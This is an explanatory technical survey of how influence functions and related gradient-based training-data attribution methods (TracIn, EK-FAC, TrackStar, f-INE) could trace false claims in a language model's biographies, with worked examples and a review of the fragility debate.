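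Even when there is a false claim, a gradient method needs the exact words the model wrote. The checker's version, "Edda Lindqvarn taught botany at Uppsala", appears nowhere in the biography, and its probability may differ from that of the original sentence in context. Span-level benchmarks avoid this problem by marking the unsupported words in the answer itself. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six such datasets into 6,461 examples, 152 of them biographies.

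Finding the exact words that are wrong is much harder than finding the sentence that contains them. On the biographies, the best detector, GPT-5-mini with reasoning, had an F1 of 0.78 for sentences but only 0.53 for individual words. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about where an error begins and ends. Across all tasks, the text this detector flagged overlapped with 75% of the spans that human annotators had marked. Huang and Lane asked GPT-5.4 to classify the spans it missed completely, and GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of them to labelling errors. Nobody checked that classification by hand, but if it is roughly right, about one in six of all human-marked spans was a labelling error.

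### Length and position

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

These are averages over whole answers, so they don't show where accuracy drops. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, and the first 100 words are equally accurate in every version, then the second 100 words must be about 90% accurate and the next 300 about 89%. Most of the drop therefore happens early. The figures for individual sentences fit this, as accuracy falls from 97% in the first sentence to 92% in the second, which is close to the average for the rest of the biography.

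Min and colleagues had seen the same pattern in all three of their systems. They suggested two explanations: biographies open with common facts such as nationality and profession, and early errors cause later ones. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with a falsified first sentence counts against the second explanation. They also found only a weak correlation, about 0.1, between errors in neighbouring claims, and none between claims further apart. More text in the context did not reduce accuracy either. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several, which suggests that it was running out of well-learned facts.

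GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may stay accurate for longer. Jafari and colleagues compared six models on general-knowledge prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote by far the most claims and had the lowest precision, 29% against 34% to 39% for the others. That comparison can't separate the effect of length from other differences between the models, so the controlled experiment by Zhao and colleagues is better evidence.

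A detector can score well using only a claim's position in the answer. In the Lindqvarn biography, a detector that rated each claim as more doubtful than the one before would rank the false claim higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.92. A gradient score could also track position if gradients tend to change over the course of an answer, so a fair test should include position as a baseline.

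### What wrong labels do to a test

Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false, and the checker gets 10% of its labels wrong at random. It labels 260 claims false: 180 of the 200 false claims and 80 of the 800 true ones. If a gradient method flags exactly the 200 false claims, it would appear to catch only 180 out of 260, or 69%, and 20 of its correct flags would look like false alarms.

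The problem gets worse as models improve. If only 10% of the claims are false, the same rate of label errors makes a perfect method appear to catch half of them. If 5% are false, which is close to GPT-4o's error rate in short biographies, the method appears to catch 32%.

AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 in a predictable way:

$$A_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (A_{\text{true}} - 0.5)\,(\pi_F - \pi_T)$$

Here $\pi_F$ is the share of claims labelled false that are actually false, and $\pi_T$ is the share of claims labelled true that are actually false. In the original example these are 180/260 and 20/740, so the last factor is about 0.67. A perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of 0.83, and one with a true AUROC of 0.75 would have a measured AUROC of 0.67. A researcher who estimates both shares from a careful human audit can calculate the true AUROC from the measured one.

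This correction works only if the label errors are random, in which case they make a good method look worse than it is. There are good reasons to think they aren't random. Checkers tend to reject true claims when evidence is hard to find, as it may be for rare names, and a gradient score might also respond to rare names. Shared errors like these can make a poor method look excellent. If the score flagged the same 260 claims as the checker, for example, it would seem perfect even though 80 of its flags were wrong.

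Automated judges can also make the same mistakes as the model they are checking. Min and colleagues describe a false claim that Samuel Oboh, a Canadian architect, is Nigerian. Some of their judges accepted it because of his name, even when given retrieved passages. The same association might well lead a model to write the claim. Checking a few hundred labels by hand, with extra attention to obscure subjects, would be more useful than adding thousands of automated ones.

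### Which claims fail, and why

Even accurate labels would not show what caused the errors. The claims about Lindqvarn's university post and her place of death would both get the label "false", although the two errors have different causes, and a lucky guess would get the label "true".

FActScore checks whether a chosen source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Wikipedia is commonly used both to train models and to check their answers, so a model that learned an error from Wikipedia could be marked correct for repeating it. Researchers therefore need to combine the labels with tests such as repeated questioning to find out whether a gradient score detects missing knowledge.

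The most direct test of gradient attribution would score it against claim labels in long answers. None of the fact-checking studies above reports such a test. They use their labels to compare language models, training methods or ways of correcting answers. Huang and Lane compared detectors, but they left out every method that needs access to the model that wrote the answer, and they invite the developers of such methods to submit results. Other studies may have run the test.

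The human-labelled biographies in *FActScore* come from commercial systems whose parameters are not public, and so do the biographies in *SHAM-Bench*, which GPT-3.5 wrote. Outside researchers therefore can't compute the gradients that attribution needs. They could run an open model on the same text, but its gradients would reflect the open model's knowledge and not that of the system that made the errors.

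Amatya and colleagues offer a better starting point because they released biographies and trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose parameters are public. A researcher could match the rejected claims to words in those biographies, recheck a sample by hand, and then test gradient sensitivity scores or input attribution. Testing training data attribution would require similar labels for a model with public training data, such as OLMo.

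## What an influence function computes for an answer and for a single claim

The most direct way to find which training documents led the model to write "Gothenburg" in Edda Lindqvarn's biography would be to retrain the model without each document in turn. This leave-one-out retraining takes one run per document, and a training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents. An influence function estimates the results of all these runs from a single trained model.

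### From a document's weight to a change in loss

The estimate starts from a smaller change than deletion, in which one document counts slightly more or less than the others. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the full derivation. Suppose that training on $n$ documents $z_1, \dots, z_n$ has found the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss. Adding a small weight $\epsilon$ to one document $z$ moves the best parameters to

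$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, z_i) + \epsilon\, L(\theta, z)$$

Setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$ removes the document, and setting it to $+1/n$ adds a second copy.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(\theta^*(\epsilon), z_i) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(\theta^*(\epsilon), z) = 0$$

This equation holds for every small $\epsilon$, which means that the left side doesn't change as $\epsilon$ changes. Differentiating it at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

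$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(\theta^*, z) = 0 \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta^*, z)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Multiplying the document's gradient by the inverse of $H$ gives how far the parameters move before the rest of the training data balances the change.

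The last step is the chain rule. Let $q$ be the text that the researcher wants to explain, called the query. Its loss changes at the rate $\nabla L(\theta^*, q)^\top\, d\theta^*/d\epsilon$. Substituting the result above and setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ gives the estimated effect of removing the document:

$$L(\theta^*_{-z}, q) - L(\theta^*, q) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(\theta^*, q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\theta^*, z)$$

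The factor $1/n$ is the same for every document, so researchers usually drop it and call the rest the influence, $\mathcal{I}(z, q)$.

With this sign convention, a positive score means that removing the document would raise the loss on the query, so the document made the query more probable. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) calls such documents proponents and those with negative scores opponents. Other authors reverse the sign. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), a positive score means that giving the document more weight raises the loss, and the paper calls such a document "harmful". These labels are confusing when a claim is false, because a "helpful" document is then one that made the model more likely to name the wrong city.

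The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, where the gradient is zero. It also assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction there, which makes the minimum unique and guarantees that $H$ has an inverse. Finally, it assumes that the change in weight is small enough that its effect is approximately linear. Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions.

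### A fit with one outlier

A problem with a single parameter satisfies the first two assumptions exactly and shows how much the third one matters. Suppose a model fits one number, $\theta$, to ten data points, nine at 2 and one at 3. The loss on a point $x$ is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\theta^* = 2.1$. The gradient of the loss on a point is $\theta - x$, which at $\theta^*$ is −0.9 for the outlier. The second derivative is 1 for every point, so $H = 1$.

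For the outlier, the formula gives $d\theta^*/d\epsilon = 0.9$. Removing it means setting $\epsilon = -0.1$, so the estimated shift is −0.09. The other nine points are all at 2, so the true shift is −0.10. The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of all ten points, including the removed one. Dividing −0.09 by the remaining curvature of 0.9 gives exactly −0.10.

A query that is also at 3 has the same gradient, −0.9, so the estimated rise in its loss is 0.1 × (−0.9) × (−0.9) = 0.081. The loss actually rises by 0.095, from 0.405 to 0.500. The estimate is too low partly because of the underestimated shift and partly because it treats a curved loss as a straight line.

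Each point at 2 has a gradient of 0.1 and an estimated effect of −0.009 on the query. These points are opponents, because removing one of them would move the fit closer to 3. Together the nine effects sum to −0.081, which exactly cancels the outlier's 0.081. At any true minimum the training gradients sum to zero, so the effects of proponents and opponents cancel for every query, true or false. The total over all documents therefore contains no information about the claim.

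Scores for groups of documents need more caution. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) points out that the first-order approximation makes influence additive, so the predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' scores. The predicted shift from removing all nine points at 2 is therefore +0.09, but the fit actually moves from 2.1 to 3, a shift of +0.90, ten times the prediction. If hundreds of pages jointly taught the model to connect Lindqvarn with Gothenburg, the sum of their scores could similarly misjudge their joint effect.

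### Replacing the Hessian

The Hessian in this example is the number 1. For a model with eight billion parameters, it would have about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, and Zhu and Cangelosi note that the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Practical methods differ mainly in what they use instead of the Hessian.

The approximation to the Hessian that requires the least compute is the identity matrix, which leaves only the dot product of the two gradients. This approximation, called gradient similarity, would be exact in the least-squares example but not in general. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a curvature of 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The query's gradient is (1, 1), and two documents have the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Gradient similarity gives both documents a score of 1. With the true Hessian, their scores are 0.1 and 10, a hundredfold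 difference, because the rest of the training data constrains the first parameter much more than the second.

Garima and colleagues arrived at gradient products by a different route, which they named TracIn. Each time training uses a document, the parameters move a little and the loss on the query changes. TracIn credits that change to the document. If plain gradient descent takes a step of size $\eta_t$ on one document at a time, the first-order estimate is

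$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t\, \nabla L(\theta_t, q)^\top \nabla L(\theta_t, z)$$

where the sum runs over the steps that used document $z$. The exact changes, before this approximation, add up over all documents to the total fall in the query's loss between the start and the end of training. Leave-one-out scores at a minimum add up to zero, so the two methods measure different things.

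The difference matters when the training data contains copies. Suppose 50 websites reproduced the same page about Lindqvarn. Deleting one copy would change almost nothing, because 49 would remain, so each copy's leave-one-out effect is close to zero. TracIn can give every copy some credit for what the model learned. That seems better for finding where a claim came from, but worse for predicting whether deleting a particular page would fix it.

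Computing TracIn exactly would require replaying all of training. The practical version multiplies the gradients at a few saved checkpoints, weights each product by the step size, and adds the results. This avoids any matrix inversion, but Barez and colleagues caution that using only selected checkpoints can make the estimates less accurate. In tests on a small model that classifies handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the first-order estimates and the real changes in loss. Scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than those from the final checkpoint, because gradients shrink as the loss levels off. GradSim, the version that Sindlinger and colleagues tested on language models, nevertheless uses only the final checkpoint.

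*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes the ideal version of TracIn as unrealistic because it requires training on one example at a time with plain gradient descent. Real training processes examples in batches, and there is no obvious way to divide a batch's exact effect among its examples. Garima and colleagues instead divide the first-order effect according to each example's gradient.

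### EK-FAC and TrackStar

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) keeps much more of the curvature. Its method, EK-FAC, first replaces the Hessian with a Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the model's outputs as linear functions of its parameters and never has negative curvature. It then adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping, so that the matrix always has an inverse. Damping also limits extreme scores. In the two-parameter example, a constant of 0.1 would reduce the second document's score from 10 to 5 and leave the first almost unchanged.

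The matrix is still far too large, so EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and gives each its own block. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is a product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. If these two vary independently, a pair of much smaller matrices can represent the whole block. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its full block would have about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, while the two smaller matrices have 285 million in total. The smaller matrices also define a set of directions in parameter space, and a further pass over the data measures how much the gradients actually vary along each one. The "E" in EK-FAC stands for "eigenvalue-corrected" and refers to this last step.

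Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of compute, but a researcher has to do it only once per model. Applying the inverse to a query's gradient is then quick, and a dot product with each document's gradient completes the score. Most of the remaining compute goes to calculating the documents' gradients. Grosse and colleagues calculated that doing this for an entire training corpus would take as much compute as training the model, and that a simple implementation would repeat it for every query.

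"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" uses two methods to reduce the computation needed to search the training data. The first scores only the 10,000 sequences that best match the query in a keyword search, which can miss influential documents that share few words with it. The second compresses each query's gradient so that many queries can be processed in one pass over the documents. The influence calculations leave out the attention layers and the embeddings. The search also covered only a fraction of the corpus, so it may have missed the most influential documents.

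These shortcuts may affect the ranking more than the finer details of the curvature do. Sindlinger and colleagues found that omitting the eigenvalue correction hardly changed the rankings (the rank correlation was at least 0.97). But the rankings they got by processing queries together, as Grosse and colleagues had, correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from two versions that compressed the documents' gradients. The check was small, with 16 pairs of sentences for each type of grammar they studied, and it doesn't show which version is closer to the exact formula.

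Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, designed TrackStar to search a whole training set. It converts each gradient into a shorter list of numbers, $\bar G$, and scores a document by the dot product $\bar G(z) \cdot \bar G(q)$, where

$$\bar G(z) = \frac{G(z)}{\lVert G(z) \rVert}, \qquad G(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

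The calculation starts on the right. Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ scales each component of the gradient by its typical size, which keeps a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating. The matrix $P$ then compresses the gradient into 65,536 numbers, each a random mixture of the original components. This random mixing roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. Park and colleagues had already used it in TRAK.

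The matrix $R$ corrects for curvature in this compressed space. Chang and colleagues estimate it partly from the documents and partly from the queries, which reduces the influence of what the queries share. Their test questions used templates such as "was born in the city of:", and without this step many of the top documents merely resembled the template. The final division gives every gradient a length of 1, so the score is the cosine of the angle between two gradients. Without this division, long and irrelevant documents often ranked highly because their gradients were large.

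A major advantage of TrackStar is that it computes each document's gradient once and can reuse it for any later query. Chang and colleagues built such an index for 365 million passages and a model with eight billion parameters. The index took up 87 terabytes, even after compression had made each gradient about 120,000 times smaller. Keeping more numbers per gradient was still improving the results for this model when the researchers reached their memory limit.

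The normalisation also discards the length of each gradient. If two documents' gradients point in the same direction but one gradient is ten times as long, the influence formula gives that gradient's document ten times the score, while TrackStar gives both documents the same score. TrackStar scores are therefore useful only for ranking documents, not for estimating a change in loss. The correction for templates is also hard to apply to long answers, because the sentences of a biography have no common template. Chang and colleagues used a general version of $R$ for their free-form tasks, which included stories the model had written.

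### One query for the answer or one for each claim

All of these methods need a query, and researchers have chosen different ones for long text. Grosse and colleagues used the model's whole response to a prompt, which could be a paragraph. Chang and colleagues did the same with their stories. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* uses one generated sentence at a time.

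The loss on an answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens. Gradients add up in the same way, and influence is proportional to the query's gradient, so a document's raw influence on the answer is the sum of its influences on the parts:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, \text{answer}) = \sum_{t} \mathcal{I}(z, y_t)$$

Positive and negative parts can cancel. The table gives invented scores for two documents and two claims from the Lindqvarn biography.

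| Training document | "Umeå" (true) | "Gothenburg" (false) | Both claims together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article on botanists in Gothenburg | −4 | +5 | +1 |
| Page of short biographies of scientists | +1 | +1 | +2 |

A search on both claims would rank the page of biographies first, although the article contributed five times as much to the false claim. In a real answer, the total would also include six other claims and all the words that carry no facts, so the top documents might mainly be ones that taught the model how to write a biography. Searching one sentence at a time reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the last sentence about Lindqvarn covers both her retirement and her death. The safest query for explaining this error is the word "Gothenburg" alone, with the rest of the biography as context.

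Cosine scores don't add up even in this simple way. Suppose that two claims have the gradients (3, 0) and (0, 4), so that the gradient for both together is (3, 4), and that a document's gradient is (1, 0). The document has a cosine of 1 with the first claim and 0 with the second, but its cosine with the pair is 0.6. In general,

$$\cos(d, g) = \sum_{c} \frac{\lVert g_c \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}\, \cos(d, g_c)$$

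where $d$ is the document's gradient, $g_c$ is the gradient for claim $c$, and $g$ is their sum. Claims with longer gradients therefore count for more, and a researcher can't recover the scores for individual claims from the score for the answer.

The length of a claim's gradient depends partly on how confident the model was. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) shows that the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token. For "Gothenburg", which had a probability of 0.40, the factor is 0.60. If the probability had been 0.95, the factor would be 0.05, and the false claim would contribute only a twelfth as much to a query for the whole answer, other things being equal. A confident error can therefore contribute very little compared with tokens the model was unsure of, such as the first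 words of a sentence that could have begun in many ways.

With "Gothenburg" as the only token in the query, the $1 - p$ factor multiplies every document's score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the factor also applies to the tokens in each training document, where it can change the ranking. If the model has learned a page well, it predicts the page's key words with confidence, and those words contribute little to the page's gradient. A document's score is also a sum or average over all its tokens, so the rest of a long page can outweigh one relevant sentence. Yu and colleagues address both problems by using a loss without the $1 - p$ factor and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens. In their tests on invented facts, the two changes together found far more of the right documents.

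Grosse and colleagues had already used this kind of breakdown to highlight the influential parts of a document, but they warn against reading it too literally. The gradient at one token depends on the text before and after it, and the highlight usually falls on the token just before the word that matters. In "President George Washington", for example, "President" is highlighted if the document was influential because the model learned to predict "George".

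### A claim in its context

A claim's gradient also depends on the text before it. When the claim follows the sentence about Lindqvarn's doctorate, the top proponents of "Uppsala" as the university where she taught might be documents from which the model learned to repeat a university it had already named. For a fact-checker's rewritten version of the claim, without the rest of the biography, the top proponents might instead be pages about Swedish botanists, but that result doesn't concern the error the model made.

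Fixing the context also means that the score only estimates how removing a document would change the probability of "Uppsala" given exactly the same earlier sentences. A model trained without the document might have written a different sentence about the doctorate, which could have changed what it wrote about her teaching. The influence score for the later claim leaves out any such effect. A score for the whole answer includes the document's effect on the earlier words, but it still concerns the probability of this particular biography, not what the retrained model would write.

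The researcher must also decide which words belong to the claim. A query for "died in Gothenburg" would give credit to obituaries that taught the model to mention a death at this point in a biography, while a query for "Gothenburg" alone concerns only the choice of city. Similarly, when TrackStar scores factual questions, it computes the query's gradient over the tokens of the answer, excluding those of the prompt.

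### Comparing a false claim with the correct version

Even a query for "Gothenburg" alone can pick up documents that have little to do with the error. A collection of obituaries may have taught the model that the name of a city follows "died in", which makes "Gothenburg" more probable and "Kiruna" too. A contrastive query removes this common part by subtracting one influence from another. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract a document's influence on an incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one. To explain a false claim, a researcher can reverse the order:

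$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z) = \mathcal{I}(z, \text{"Gothenburg"}) - \mathcal{I}(z, \text{"Kiruna"})$$

The contrastive query subtracts a document's influence on the true city, "Kiruna", from its influence on the false one, "Gothenburg". Both words must follow the same text. A positive result means that the document made the false city more likely relative to the true one. Suppose the obituaries have an influence of +3 on each word, while a report of Lindqvarn's lectures in Gothenburg has +2 on "Gothenburg" and −1 on "Kiruna". The ordinary query uses only the influence on "Gothenburg", so it ranks the obituaries first. The contrastive query gives the obituaries 0 and the lecture report +3.

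When the contrastive score is a difference between raw influence scores, it estimates, up to the constant factor $1/n$, how far the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities would fall if the document were not in the training data. For "Gothenburg" and "Kiruna", this log ratio is log(0.40/0.01), or about 3.7. Park and colleagues state the influence formula for any measurable output of a model, not only the loss, so it applies to this log ratio. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract cosine scores, and their difference no longer has this interpretation because the gradient for each version of the sentence has been scaled separately.

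The contrast also makes negative scores useful. If the model trained on the newspaper report of Lindqvarn's death in Kiruna, that report might be an opponent of "Gothenburg" and a proponent of "Kiruna", and so have a strongly negative contrast. Grosse and colleagues restricted their analysis to proponents, so a search like theirs for "Gothenburg" would not return the report.

The main drawback of a contrastive query is that it needs an alternative. Sindlinger and colleagues had matched pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, but they acknowledge that such pairs are unavailable in more realistic settings. A fact-checker that finds no evidence for "Gothenburg" may not know that the correct answer is Kiruna. The researcher could use another plausible city, such as Stockholm, but the result would explain why the model preferred one wrong answer to another. Some false claims have no natural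 alternative. If Lindqvarn had never joined an expedition, no correct destination could replace "Svalbard".

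## The case that influence functions are fragile, and the replies

An influence score is a prediction of how a model's output would change if the model were retrained without a given document. If a document has a high score for "Gothenburg" in the Lindqvarn biography, retraining without it should make that word less probable. Critics have tested such predictions by retraining small classifiers and, for language models, by planting training documents that should score highly, and the predictions often failed.

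Defenders of influence functions reply that the early tests were flawed, that influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining, and that retraining is too noisy to serve as a standard. All three replies have some merit, but not all of them help a user who wants to know why a claim is false.

### Estimates that don't match retraining

The best-known critique is *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, by Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020). They began with a network that classifies iris flowers from four measurements, which was small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. This ruled out a poor approximation of the curvature as the cause of any errors. They removed training examples one at a time, retrained the network each time, and compared the real changes in loss with those estimated by influence functions. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation,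 which is 1 if two rankings are the same and around 0 if they are unrelated.

The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The largest curvature of the loss rose with depth, which offers a partial explanation, since a straight-line estimate becomes inaccurate sooner where the loss curves sharply.

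They then moved to image classifiers, from a small network with 2,600 parameters to the much deeper ResNet50. These are the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay:

| Network | Digits, hardest query | Digits, median query | Photos, hardest query | Photos, median query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
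| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The "hardest query" is the test image with the highest loss. The choice of query often mattered as much as the choice of network, so estimates that are good on average could still be poor for one particular claim. Weight decay did not reliably improve the estimates. On the photos, VGG13 had a correlation of 0.73 without it and 0.63 with it.

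These figures may also overstate how well the method works, because Basu and colleagues retrained only for the 40 training images that the method had ranked highest. In a separate test on the small CNN, the correlation was much worse for images with low scores. A test of the top 40 would miss any training example that matters but gets a low score, and so would a user who reads only the top of the list.

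Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, attributed the apparent fragility to the testing procedure. They repeated the iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They also showed that the Spearman correlation can mislead. Two of their networks scored about 0.85, although the estimates followed the real changes closely in one and deviated widely in the other. They questioned the common shortcut of retraining from the finished parameters instead of from scratch. On a digit classifier, the loss fluctuated during such retraining, which suggests that the model had left the minimum where the estimate applied.

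The iris result from Epifano and colleagues is weaker than it looks, because they retrained only the last layer of each network and computed influence for that layer alone. With the earlier layers frozen, fitting an ordinary last layer is a convex problem, where influence functions should work, so extra layers beneath it may have done little to make the estimates worse. On larger networks, they saw the correlation fall sharply, much as Basu and colleagues had, and they did not settle on a cause.

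They conclude that flawed tests are no evidence against the explanations. That is fair, but anyone who relies on an explanation still needs evidence for it, which flawed tests can't provide. Basu and colleagues had defended the shortcut with a check in which retraining from scratch gave similar correlations.

Large datasets also make the effect of removing one example harder to measure. Removing one of 150 irises removes about 0.7% of the data, while removing one of the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues indexed removes about 0.0000003%. Basu and colleagues ran into this problem on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photos, where the correlations were below 0.15. When they trained the original model a little longer on all the photos, the loss on one query fell by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing a single photo.

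### A question about the finished model

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) accept that the estimates don't match retraining, but argue that they are accurate answers to a different question.

The ten-point fit from the previous section, with nine points at 2 and an outlier at 3, shows how the questions can have different answers. Suppose the parameter starts at 0 and training stops after three gradient steps of size 0.5, when the parameter is about 1.84, short of the best value of 2.1. A researcher then deletes the outlier and continues training until the loss stops falling. The parameter rises by 0.16 to 2.00. This rise comes entirely from the additional training, because the outlier had been pulling the fit upwards. The influence formula gives a change of −0.12, which at least has the right sign for the effect of the deletion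 itself.

Bae and colleagues wrote down an objective that leaves out the effect of additional training. If $\theta^s$ are the parameters at which training stopped and $f(\theta, x_i)$ is the model's output on training input $x_i$, the new parameters are

$$\theta_{\text{PBR}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i),\, f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,L(\theta, z) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

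They call the solution the proximal Bregman response. The first term penalises any change in the model's outputs on the training data. It uses the Bregman divergence,

$$D_i(y, y^s) = L_i(y) - L_i(y^s) - \nabla L_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s)$$

which is the loss at the new output $y$ minus a straight-line forecast of that loss from the old output $y^s$. For squared error, it is half the squared change in the output. For a language model, it grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the original ones. The second term favours parameters that fit document $z$ less well, and the last term keeps the parameters close to where they were, with $\lambda$ as the damping constant.

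The first term compares the model's predictions with its own earlier predictions rather than the training text, so $\theta^s$ is the best solution until the second term is added. Unfinished training can therefore no longer distort the result. In the ten-point fit, without damping, the objective gives a change of −0.13, close to the formula's −0.12. Influence functions that use damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix, as EK-FAC does, are a linear approximation to this response.

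Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with three possible standards on a digit-recognition task. The table gives Spearman correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
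| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They removed only 20 random examples per network, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the difference between the first and last columns is too large to be chance. Removing random examples instead of the top-ranked ones may also explain why the correlations with retraining are even lower than those Basu and colleagues found.

The mismatch with retraining came mainly from three sources: restarting from random parameters, the damping term's pull towards the old parameters, and unfinished training. The linear approximation and the approximate inverse of the Hessian caused much smaller errors. Unfinished training contributed most in a two-layer language model, the test closest to the Lindqvarn case. The tests showed no strong effect of depth. The linear approximation became more accurate in wider networks, but sharply less accurate when more of the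 data was removed at once, as it does in the ten-point fit.

Whether this rescues the method depends on what the user means by a cause. Suppose a report of Lindqvarn's lectures in Gothenburg scores highly for the false claim about her death. If the estimate is accurate, adjusting the trained model to fit that report slightly worse, while changing its other predictions as little as possible, would make "Gothenburg" less probable. This helps show what supports the error in the current model, but it doesn't establish that a model trained without the report would have avoided it. Such a model might have learned the same association from another page, or learned differently from all the later training data.

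Bae and colleagues argue that common uses of influence functions, such as finding influential or mislabelled examples, don't require an exact match with retraining. That is reasonable if the goal is a list of documents to inspect. But a developer who plans to delete the lecture report and train the next model without it needs to predict the effect of retraining, and the close match with the proximal Bregman response doesn't provide that prediction.

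### Noise in retraining

Retraining is also an imperfect standard because training involves randomness. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that this randomness causes the low correlations between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining, and that these correlations are not evidence that the two methods are incompatible.

Suppose that removing the lecture report lowers the log probability of "Gothenburg" by 0.02 on average, while random differences between runs have a standard deviation of 0.2. To measure the effect with a standard error of 0.01, a researcher would need about 800 training runs with the report and 800 without it. If removing 50 similar pages together lowered the log probability by 1.0, the researcher could probably detect the effect with a single pair of runs.

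Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define influence as the difference between the distribution of outputs from models trained with the document and the distribution from models trained without it. Comparing averages is only one way to measure that difference. A document might leave the average probability of "Gothenburg" at 0.40 but determine whether all training runs end up near 0.40 or split evenly between 0.10 and 0.70. In a small regression experiment, removing one training point changed the average prediction most, but removing a different point changed the distribution most and made predictions far more uncertain.

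This view also implies a limit on what any explanation can achieve. If half of all training runs on the same data produce a model that outputs "Gothenburg," the error is partly due to chance, and no list of documents can fully explain it.

Attribution scores vary between runs too. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a digit classifier twice and changed only the order of two images. One image scored highly when it came early in training and much lower when it came later. Their remedy is to treat influence as a hypothesis test. Imagine a tester who sees the result of a training run and must decide whether the data included a particular document. The easier the decision, the greater the document's influence. If the tester raises false alarms at rate $\alpha$ and misses at rate $\beta$, the influence is

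$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With 16% false alarms and 50% misses, $\mu$ is about 1. A value of 0 means that the tester can do no better than guess.

Running this test literally would take hundreds of training runs. The f-INE algorithm instead collects gradient products at many points in one run, for batches with and without the document, and compares the two sets. Panda and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.1-8B after adding 50 instructions with a negative slant on Joe Biden to its fine-tuning data. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of these instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models. Across three training runs, f-INE's scores varied 64% less than LESS's.

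Lower variation is helpful, but a score can be stable and still wrong. The algorithm also uses variation between the steps of one run to stand in for variation between runs, and the two may differ. A fifth of the training set is also a lot of examples to check when tracing the source of one claim.

### How much of the failure noise explains

If noise were the only problem, influence functions should do well once researchers average it out. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) makes it possible to test this prediction.

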